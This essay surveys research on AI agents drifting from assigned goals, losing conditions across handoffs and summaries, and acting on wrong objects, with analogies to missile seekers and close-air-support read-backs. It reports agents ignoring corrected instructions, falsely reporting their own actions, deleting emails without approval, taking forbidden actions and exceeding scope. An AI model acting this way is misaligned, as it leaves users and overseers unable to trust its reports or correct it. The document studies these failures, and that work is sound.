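The agent faced four kinds of pressure as the simulation moved from one trading quarter to the next. News stories reported that the fund was struggling or that its rivals were thriving. Employees and stakeholders complained by email about the fund's direction. Unrelated technical questions served as distractions. Once the agent had begun to buy the wrong stocks, further news stories praised its strategy. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

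The main drift score compares a run without pressure to a run with it. If the agent puts 80% of its available budget into stocks that serve its goal in the run without pressure and 60% in the run with pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score can't go below 0 or above 1, and the researchers averaged it over 20 pairs of runs.

The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are now useful mainly for what they suggest about the causes of the agents' behavior.

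When the prompt simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest. Describing the assigned goal in the prompt as the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

The messages worked best when they appealed to the helpfulness and honesty that developers train into models. An email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds had more effect than a blunt demand. An agent swayed by such an email has not obviously gone wrong, since a human manager who kept hearing from unhappy stakeholders might reasonably ask whether the goal still applied. The score counts the change in purchases as drift, whatever the reason.

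In a harder test, the agent had to leave its goal and come back to it. The prompt told it to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions later, and to switch when the fund met a set condition. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal beyond 100,000 tokens, even with the emails and news stories added. It showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell part of the high-emission holdings it had built up. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying.

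Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of the text caused the drift by replacing the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift fell sharply on almost every measure, so distance from the instruction explains little. When they restored the user messages but replaced everything the agent had said and done with a meaningless sentence, drift rose as the phase got longer. After 32 quarters of the original profit phase, an agent's context holds 32 examples of buying for profit and one instruction to stop. The researchers suspect pattern-matching, meaning that agents copy their own earlier behaviour.

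The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. The test's design is also weak, because an agent that copies the meaningless sentence can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score whatever its goal. The test therefore shows that the models copied what they were shown, which isn't quite the same as adopting the goal behind it.

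### Inheriting a track that is already wrong

Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two with and without extended reasoning. All five stayed at or very near zero drift over 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again.

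The researchers then gave each newer model the history of one 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it trade for ten more quarters. The original goal was still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

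This is much like taking over a track that is already wrong. Suppose a tracker has switched from its target truck to a lookalike, and an engineer replaces the software in mid-pursuit with a better version that starts from the stored template. Because that template already describes the lookalike, the better version will follow the wrong truck more reliably than the old one did.

The newer models still had the original instruction word for word, like a tracker that keeps its first template, but nothing forces a language model to check its work against that instruction. How much weight a model gives one old instruction against 30 quarters of contrary examples depends on its training, and apparently varies a great deal between models.

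Part of the inherited drift may have a duller explanation. Menon and colleagues score the current state of the portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (budget in goal-serving stocks − budget in the others) / total budget

The score ranges from 0, when all the money is in the right stocks, to 1, when all of it is in the wrong ones. An agent that inherits the wrong stocks can reach 0 only by selling them. In the longer goal-switching runs, most models spent new money correctly but didn't sell the old holdings. The researchers count this as drift because their prompt explicitly told agents to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. When the researchers left that requirement out of the main inheritance test, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully. An agent that buys correctly but keeps its old holdings seems to have the right goal without recognizing that it also applies to those holdings.

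A model's history sometimes influenced its behavior more than a new instruction did. In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A principal who corrects an order halfway through a task can't assume that the agent will follow the correction.

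These results come from ten runs per experiment, and the main inheritance test used a single history from one weak model. Preliminary tests in a simulated emergency department suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting. None of the models is still at the frontier, so the ranking is not a reliable guide to current products.

### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied failures in ordinary use, whereas the pressures in the trading simulation were designed by researchers. They collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They built a first list of failure categories by reading posts, then used GPT-5.1 to search for missing categories and sort the whole collection. GPT-5.1 identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

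The researchers counted only complaints about how an agent handled the work a user had given it. They excluded service outages, vague grumbling and lack of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. Two researchers also labelled 95 posts by hand. On those posts, about 95% of the labels GPT-5.1 assigned were correct, but it missed roughly a third of the labels it should have assigned.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Main categories |
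|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), wasting resources (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected plan (11.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | False reports of its own actions (10.3%), of its environment (3.2%) or of its tools (3.1%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Work outside the task (7.5%), consequential action without asking (4.2%) |
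| Social norms | 6.8% | Unwarranted confidence (3.6%), yielding to the user against the evidence (1.4%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | A single category, close to reward hacking |

These are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 people judging each category. They ranked the failures by how many people had encountered them, and this ranking had almost no correlation with the one from Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For example, 13 of 16 people had encountered excessive flattery or apology, which made up only 1.3% of the Reddit failures. People presumably post about failures that waste their time or money. More worryingly, the failures that people in the survey rated as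 most serious were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice.

One can roughly sort the Reddit failures by whether the user had stated the expectation, though Mittal and colleagues don't do so. In about a quarter of them, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, which violates a stated expectation, or departed from a plan, which often does. In another 36%, it kept running without progress, wasted resources, did work outside the task or took consequential steps without asking. Some of these users had surely stated a limit, but many probably thought it too obvious to mention.

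None of the 23 categories covers an agent that works on the wrong file or account, partly because the researchers defined their subject as the way agents carry out a task. Such an error is also hard to recognise in a complaint. If an agent deletes the wrong backup, the user sees a deletion she didn't ask for, and anyone sorting her post could file it under work outside the task. That person can't tell from the post whether the agent misread which backup she meant, or understood her and misjudged what it was allowed to do. An exact file path would prevent the first error, while the second calls for a limit or a request for confirmation.

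Asking an agent to state its objective is one way to tell whether it has lost the objective or still has it but fails to act on it. Arike and colleagues asked this at the end of their hardest test. GPT-4o mini gave a goal close to the competing one in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini had apparently lost the objective, while Menon and colleagues' reasoning models often had it and failed to act on it. But an agent's own statement is weak evidence, as Anthropic learned when it relied on what Claude said it believed.

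### Passing a task down a chain

Agents increasingly create new handoffs by giving parts of a task to other agents. A long-running agent also creates a new handoff, to itself, when its context window fills up and it replaces its history with a summary.

If each handoff independently has a 95% chance of keeping a condition such as "unless it proves to be an ambulance", the condition has about a 77% chance (0.95^5) of surviving five handoffs. If the order contains four such conditions, each kept or lost independently of the others, the chance that all four survive is only about 36%.

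Strong models can do far better than this when they only have to copy. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote briefs of twelve facts each, including deadlines and prohibitions, and passed them through six agents. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to restate it in full. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, the sixth message held at least 97.3% of the facts in every format Zeng tried. With a much smaller model, it held between 61% and 82%, depending on the format. Zeng contrasts these results with an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such a collapse requires either a weak model or stages that transform the content. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) fits this explanation fairly well. Its models repeatedly translated a text between languages, and small changes built up, though tighter instructions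 reduced them.

Most agents have to summarise, plan or reinterpret, and a condition can lose its force in the process even if it is still written down. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using 1,296 simulated office tasks across six model configurations. In each task, a reviewer model correctly identified a condition that had to be met before work could continue, such as a security approval. A model then wrote a handoff note, and another acted on it. When the researchers carried the condition forward unchanged, it always kept its force and no agent took the forbidden action. When the note left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, the condition lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened or removed the condition in 97.2% of notes and led to the forbidden action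 in 31.9% of cases.

In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval, but no longer as a reason to stop. The approval was described as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

The researchers tested two fixes on 64 damaged notes, with two executors acting on each note. Without a fix, the executors took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full condition to the notes reduced that to zero. Telling the executors to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6%, but the notes stayed damaged, so any later agent that relied on one without such a check would face the same problem.

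The experiment by Sun and colleagues is better evidence of how conditions fail than of how often they do, so the 97.2% should not be used as a typical loss. They chose ways of writing the notes that were likely to weaken a condition, and they used a single model response to simulate the repeated summaries. The executors were also told to treat the note as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding. An agent that could look up the original policy might well have stopped.

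The same loss happens when an agent summarises its own history. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before a summary replaced its history, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%).

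In wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that the summarising methods kept an average of only 17% of such conditions. But GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the material and the prompt, and some methods kept about 90% when the history was a tenth as long. Models are generally prompted to summarise the task's objective, its current state and the next steps, so they can easily leave out a limit on how to do the work. A separate program that collected the user's conditions and attached them to the summary kept more than 90% of them.

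### Why the handoffs aren't independent

Zeng's results contradict the yardstick's assumption that every handoff carries the same risk, regardless of what happened at earlier ones. When the small model wrote its messages in JSON, a structured data format, only 80% of the facts survived the first step. If each later step had been equally damaging, 0.8^6, or about 26%, would have remained after all six, but about 75% did. The model lost facts when it converted the brief to JSON, and after that it mostly copied what was there.

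Conditions also differ in how easily they get lost. In an invented example, nine out of ten conditions always survive, and the tenth has a 50% chance of surviving each handoff. On average, 95% of the conditions survive one handoff and about 90% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5^5) survive five, because the fragile conditions mostly disappear early and the rest are safe. Variation of this kind always makes the average higher than the yardstick predicts, but that helps little if the fragile condition is the one about the ambulance.

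Other kinds of dependence make things worse. Once one agent has turned a requirement into a suggestion, the next has less reason to keep it. Errors also persist, because an agent that sees only the previous message has nothing to check it against. When Zeng replaced a name in the third message with a false one, the false name survived to the sixth message in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

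In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much harm comes from summarising summaries. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, played 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents each played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The chains of agents lost 19% to 48% of what the single agent had gained from experience. A new agent given the complete record did as well as the agent that had played the earlier rounds, so the loss didn't come from changing agents.

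Liu then let each writer read the complete record before writing a note of the same length. On the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% of the loss for one of the two strongest models and 82% for the other. Asking for a more careful or better organised note helped little. For a tracker, reading the complete record would be like going back to the recorded video instead of updating each template from the previous one.

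The agents in Liu's chains, however, were passing on discoveries. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next about one time in seven, because each new agent played the game and could learn the rule again. An agent can't relearn a principal's conditions this way. For example, it could not discover from an inbox that its user wanted to approve every deletion.

A short test can miss slow damage. According to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), frontier models from that spring degraded documents by 25% on average over 20 delegated interactions, although most of the tested models handled Python code without loss. At a steady rate, that would mean keeping about 98.6% each time, so a test of one or two interactions would show little damage. This measure of document damage doesn't show whether the agent still had its instructions. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a search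 system that could pass work to other agents gave less accurate answers than a single agent in 22 of 32 combinations of model and test. The accuracy scores likewise don't show whether the question was lost in the handoff or the second agent just searched badly.

### Whether the agent understood the purpose

An agent could pass nearly all of these tests without knowing why its principal wanted the task done. The trading agents learned that they should cut emissions, but the experiments did not need to specify whether the imaginary fund wanted this to satisfy a regulator, please its clients or slow climate change. An agent that bought the right stocks by copying its first few purchases would score as well as one that understood the fund's reasons.

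To test whether an agent understands the purpose of a condition, researchers would need cases where the same words call for different actions. Sun and colleagues suggest something close to this, pairing tasks in which a condition still holds with tasks in which something has happened that justifies changing it. Suppose a document needs a security review before anyone shares it, but in one version of the task the company has since published it in full on its website. An agent that blocks sharing in both versions has kept the condition but may have missed its purpose, while one that allows sharing in both has lost the condition. An agent that treats the two versions differently gives some evidence of understanding, though it could still be reacting to a familiar phrase. Even if it does understand the purpose, it might be right to ask before acting.

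Perfect adherence to an instruction isn't always desirable, either. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that strongly resist drift may also be harder to correct. In their emergency department simulation, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and part of the pressure to abandon it came from patients dying. An agent would score badly whether it turned to the sickest patients or merely lost track of its instructions.

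## Where a seeker stops resembling an AI agent, and which checks carry over

Unlike a seeker, an AI agent can ask before it acts if it can't tell whether a condition still serves its purpose. This is one of several differences between them. Some make the lock-on a poor model of an AI agent, while others make the problems it illustrates worse in agents.

### Purpose that nobody stated

Suppose a user tells an agent, "I'm ill, cancel my meetings on Thursday." A good agent will probably notify the other attendees and keep her video call with the doctor, though she mentioned neither. A seeker can't do anything like this. The argument about intent assumed that a handoff conveys only the referent, as a lock does, but an ordinary request in words conveys more. This is a good reason to think the comparison misleads.

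However, the purpose the agent infers is another representation that the principal doesn't see. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 74 web tasks such as ordering food or booking a stay. Another model played the users, rewriting each request in the words of a particular sort of person, who might leave out a requirement or add one. The average completion score fell from 0.69 with the original instructions to 0.44 with the rewritten ones. In 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user raised and still got a requirement wrong. The drop somewhat overstates the problem, because in another 11% of those runs the agent stopped where the user had asked it to, and the scoring program counted that as a failure.

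So an agent can receive far more of its principal's intent than a seeker can, but the principal is hardly better able to tell how much the agent received.

### Steps the agent chooses

Engineers fix a seeker's method in advance, whereas an agent under open delegation chooses its own steps and can hand some of them to other agents. Much of what went wrong in Anthropic's incidents involved the choice of means, such as publishing a package on a public registry. The seeker model is of little help with such choices because a seeker has only one means of reaching its target.

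The comparison works better for the individual steps. Most steps act on an object, such as a branch to delete or a server to restart, which the agent often has to identify. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on 69 software-operations tasks modelled on documented incidents and known tool behaviour. It kept each task the same and varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely the instruction identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. In runs where the agent acted, it touched a wrong object 9.6% of the time when the instruction named the object exactly, and 75.1% of the time when the instruction used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". The models were mostly small, and the agents ran in a mode that never paused for approval, so these rates probably don't apply to the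 best current products.

A long task therefore contains many small lock-ons, and the agent designates most of the targets itself. If the agent picks out 40 objects, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%.

### Asking and refusing

A seeker can at most report that it found no match, but an agent can briefly return the decision to its principal by asking a question, so the handoff doesn't have to be final. This is a serious objection to the comparison, because most of the trouble with a lock is that the operator can't correct the representation after the handoff, whereas a principal can correct it in conversation.

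An agent's ability to refuse or ask questions only helps if the agent uses it. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents explicitly refused in at most 2.5% of runs and asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5%, depending on the model and the harness. An agent that asks in 1.7% of runs differs little from a seeker in this respect.

### Hours instead of seconds

Changes in the world matter far more during an afternoon-long task than in the last seconds of a missile's flight, so the comparison understates that problem. An agent's goal can also drift under pressure from emails, or a summary can omit a limit, and neither problem has a real counterpart in a ten-second dive. But a principal can check on a long task several times, which she can't do during a dive.

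Comparing elapsed times exaggerates the difference, though, because some errors build up with each update rather than with time. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions before it turned to the real company, and a tracker running at 30 images a second makes that many updates in one minute. Template drift may therefore be a reasonable model for a long agent task, at least where each step starts from the result of the last.

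### Objectives with no object

The biggest problem with the comparison seems to be that a target implies one right answer and a definite end, and an objective like "make the site faster" has neither. The user has no particular result in mind and would be happy with many different ones. A seeker finishes when it reaches its target, but a site can nearly always be made faster.

The point about proxies applies almost unchanged to an AI agent. If a user asks an agent to make a site faster, the agent has to turn "faster" into a measurement, perhaps the average loading time of the home page, and it could improve that measurement by removing the product photographs. It might also work on the test copy of the site when the user meant the live one. But the user can't confirm a lock before the agent has chosen a measurement, because until then she has nothing to look at.

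### Reading back what was understood

Pilots and soldiers have a well-developed routine for making sure they mean the same object. In close air support, aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, so a misunderstanding can kill the people who asked for help. Under public US doctrine, a controller, usually on the ground, gives the pilot a briefing in a standard order. The pilot reads back the target's location and elevation and any restrictions on the attack. If the pilot has to find the target by sight, the two of them discuss what each can see, generally working from large landmarks to small ones, until both are satisfied. The controller clears the attack only after that, and either of them can call it off.

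When an attack relies on coordinates, the pilot enters them and then reads them back from the aircraft's system rather than from handwritten notes, so the read-back checks the data that will guide the weapon. An agent that answers "Understood, I'll delete the old backup" has only repeated the user's words. A useful read-back would name the file, give its date and mention that it is the only backup. For "make the site faster", it would give the site's address, how speed will be measured, when the agent will stop, and what it will leave alone.

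A read-back can't catch an error that both parties share. In December 2001, an American controller in Afghanistan changed the battery in his GPS receiver, and the device restarted showing his own position. According to The Washington Post's later account, he passed those coordinates to a bomber as the target's. Even a perfect read-back would have repeated the wrong coordinates. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies.

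An agent's stated plan may also differ from what it does, because a language model writes its read-back separately from its later actions. A pilot, by contrast, reads from the system that steers the weapon. The read-back check is much stronger if software then restricts the agent to the file it named.

### Stopping when the referent is lost

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

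The directive's 2012 edition also required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if the communications link failed, they would not select and engage targets an operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 edition drops this rule and mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure. Part of the rule survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. Neither edition requires a weapon to stop merely because the link is lost. But without a link, the weapon can't get further operator input, so if it can't complete the engagement as intended, the only remaining option is to end it.

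*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) treats the end-or-ask rule, which was already in the 2012 edition, as a clear case of direct human control. That is right for a weapon that asks. A weapon that breaks off by itself follows a rule engineers built in, which seems closer to what the paper calls control by design. Such a weapon also has to detect that it can't do as intended. It can easily detect that it has run out of time or left an area, but it usually can't detect that the truck it is targeting is an ambulance.

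The rule carries over well to agents whose objective includes something that can go missing, such as a file or a machine. The agent also needs a working way to stop, which Anthropic's test software once failed to provide. An objective like making a site faster has nothing that can go missing in the same way, so the principal needs a substitute rule, perhaps to stop after five attempts without improvement. That would also address the most common complaint Mittal and colleagues found, which was that agents keep running without making progress.

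### Letting authority expire

An expiry time doesn't depend on the executor's understanding, so it can end an agent's authority even if the agent has misread everything else. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents access to sensitive systems only for as long as the immediate task lasts, and having the system cancel that access along the whole chain of agents if one of them begins to behave suspiciously.

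How long the authority should last depends on how quickly circumstances change. Suppose again that events which would change the principal's mind happen on average once every 30 minutes. To keep the chance of such an event before expiry below 10%, her authority would have to expire after −30 × ln 0.9, or about 3.2 minutes, and she would have to renew it nearly 40 times during a two-hour task. If such events happen on average only once a week, her authority could last almost 18 hours with the same 10% limit. Expiry is therefore practical for most office work, but in a fast-changing situation it amounts to constant supervision.

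Authority that expires partway through a task can also do harm. An agent that loses access while moving a database may leave some records in the old location and others in the new one. Its permission to finish safely or undo the work has to outlast its permission to start anything new.

### Saying what is out of bounds

The prompts in Anthropic's tests set hardly any limits, and a controlled experiment shows how much that can matter. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context or the limits, one at a time. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, and gave the agents some tools whose use would break the task's rules. The agents stayed within the limits in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete, 46.6% when the limits were ambiguous, and 4.7% when the limits were left out.

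The last figure suggests that agents seldom supply missing limits themselves. It doesn't measure disobedience, because the agents were never given the rules they broke and the extra tools made violations easy. The first figure suggests that stating limits works very well in ordinary tasks, but Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's later simulations suggests that it may work less well under pressure.

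Nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't touch, so it is usually safer to list what it may touch and have software enforce the list. Tomašev and colleagues would let a principal grant permission to read particular rows of a database and nothing else. An agent that delegates part of its task could pass on only the access that part needs. Such limits hold even if an agent misreads its instructions. However, an access rule can't express an exception such as "unless it proves to be an ambulance", so it protects the conditions that are easiest to state.

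Naming the right object doesn't always limit the effects either. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents exceeded the intended scope in 60% and 77% of runs on the two groups of tasks that involved shared systems, such as web traffic routing. The rate was below 38% on every other group. A change to a shared system can affect things the user never mentioned, so a statement of limits has to cover side effects as well as objects.

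### Whether agents notice and ask

Tomašev and colleagues want agents not only to respect limits but also to notice when a request breaks no rule yet is so ambiguous in context that they should challenge the principal or ask a person to check. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction". They are mainly worried about long chains of delegation, where a small misunderstanding can pass from one agent to the next if each complies.

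Huang and colleagues estimated how answering the questions that agents already ask could affect their results. No agent in the experiment received an answer, so the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent had asked for information with the average result of the same system when it had complete instructions. A run counts as a success if the agent finishes the task and stays within the limits.

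| What the instruction lacked | Success observed | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | Not applicable |
| A clear goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Any goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Clear context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Key context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Clear limits | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Any statement of limits | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers help most when the goal is missing, adding about 24 percentage points. They add only about 3 points when the limits are unclear or missing, mainly because the agents hardly ever asked. No run without stated limits succeeded, so if the runs with questions were otherwise typical, a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in about 4% of those runs (3.2 / 76.5). The same calculation implies that they asked in nearly a third of the runs without a goal. A missing goal stops the work, but an agent with no stated limits can finish the task without noticing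 the gap.

The estimates optimistically assume that the user answers completely and the agent makes full use of the answer. Answers would add only about 18,000 tokens, or 15%, to the average run without a goal, largely because the agent could do the work once it had an answer. In most of the other conditions, they would slightly reduce the total. These figures leave out the user's time.

How often an agent asks the user questions depends heavily on its harness. Huang and colleagues tested four harnesses with incomplete instructions. One produced questions in 26.6% of runs, and the other three in 8.5% to 10.7%. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its developer's harness as in another, and suspect that an explicit tool for asking the user caused the difference.

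Asking more often is not enough if the questions are poor. The agents that Li and colleagues tested asked 609 questions, about one for every five runs, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question did not recover the lost performance. Training may help. According to *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to decide when to clarify asked questions about 86% of the vague instructions in one test set. Across all the instructions, including clear ones, it correctly judged whether a question was necessary 84% of the time.

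### What a question costs

One objection to all this is that people delegate to save themselves trouble, and a user who has to answer a question at every step might as well do the work. Tomašev and colleagues accept part of the objection and warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of the requested actions were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it does show that the prompts rarely change what the agent does.

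A simple rule balances the two sides. Let p be the chance that the agent is about to make an error, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of asking. If the answer would certainly prevent the error, the agent should ask when

p × L > c

If an error would mean a loss of 100 and asking a question a loss of 2, the break-even point is a 2% chance of error. The question is worth asking at 5%, where the expected loss from an error is 5, but at 1% that loss is only 1 and the agent should carry on. Tomašev and colleagues recommend something similar without numbers. They suggest little friction where either the stakes or the uncertainty is low, and more where the agent meets higher uncertainty or a situation nobody anticipated.

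Current agents seem to follow only part of this rule. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, agents asked more often as uncertainty about the object raised p, but they almost ignored L. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have spread to shared systems.

The rule also assumes that the agent knows p, which is doubtful when a limit is missing and nothing in the instruction indicates it. Some answers also won't prevent the error. If only one in four does, the expected saving at a 5% chance of error falls from 5 to 1.25, and the question is no longer worth asking. Users can't answer some questions at all, a problem that *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines for software tasks.

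Small risks also add up. Suppose a task involves 50 choices, each with a 1% chance of an error that does 100 units of harm. None is worth a separate question, but together they have an expected loss of 50 units. A single read-back listing all 50 choices might take the equivalent of 10 units of the user's time and attention. If it caught half the errors, it would prevent an expected loss of 25 units. It therefore makes sense to collect minor doubts into one message at the start and save interruptions for doubts that are serious on their own.

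Users' complaints only weakly support the objection. In the collection by Mittal and colleagues, 1.2% of reported failures involve agents that asked needlessly, and 4.2% involve agents that took consequential steps without asking. People have few chances to complain about questions when agents rarely ask any, so these proportions could change if developers followed the advice of Tomašev and colleagues.

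### When nobody can answer

If the principal is asleep or the link is down, the agent has to compare the expected loss from going ahead with the loss from stopping. Suppose that stopping would lose 10, because the work would be late, and that an error would lose 100. The agent should now go ahead unless the chance of error is above 10%. When the chance is between 2% and 10%, it will take risks that it would have asked about if the principal had been reachable.

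An agent can often reduce the loss instead. If it is unsure which backup to delete, it can move the most likely one to a holding folder, where a mistake might mean a loss of 5 rather than 100. Even a 15% chance of error then gives an expected loss of only 0.75, and the user can decide in the morning which backup to delete.

A munition in its final dive has no reversible option comparable to a holding folder. By this calculation, even a small doubt should make it stop, whereas the robot vehicle carrying the casualty may be right to go ahead despite considerable doubt. An executor that has lost contact can't ask its principal whether to stop or go ahead when in doubt, so she has to include that choice in the original order, along with some idea of how much a delay would matter to her.
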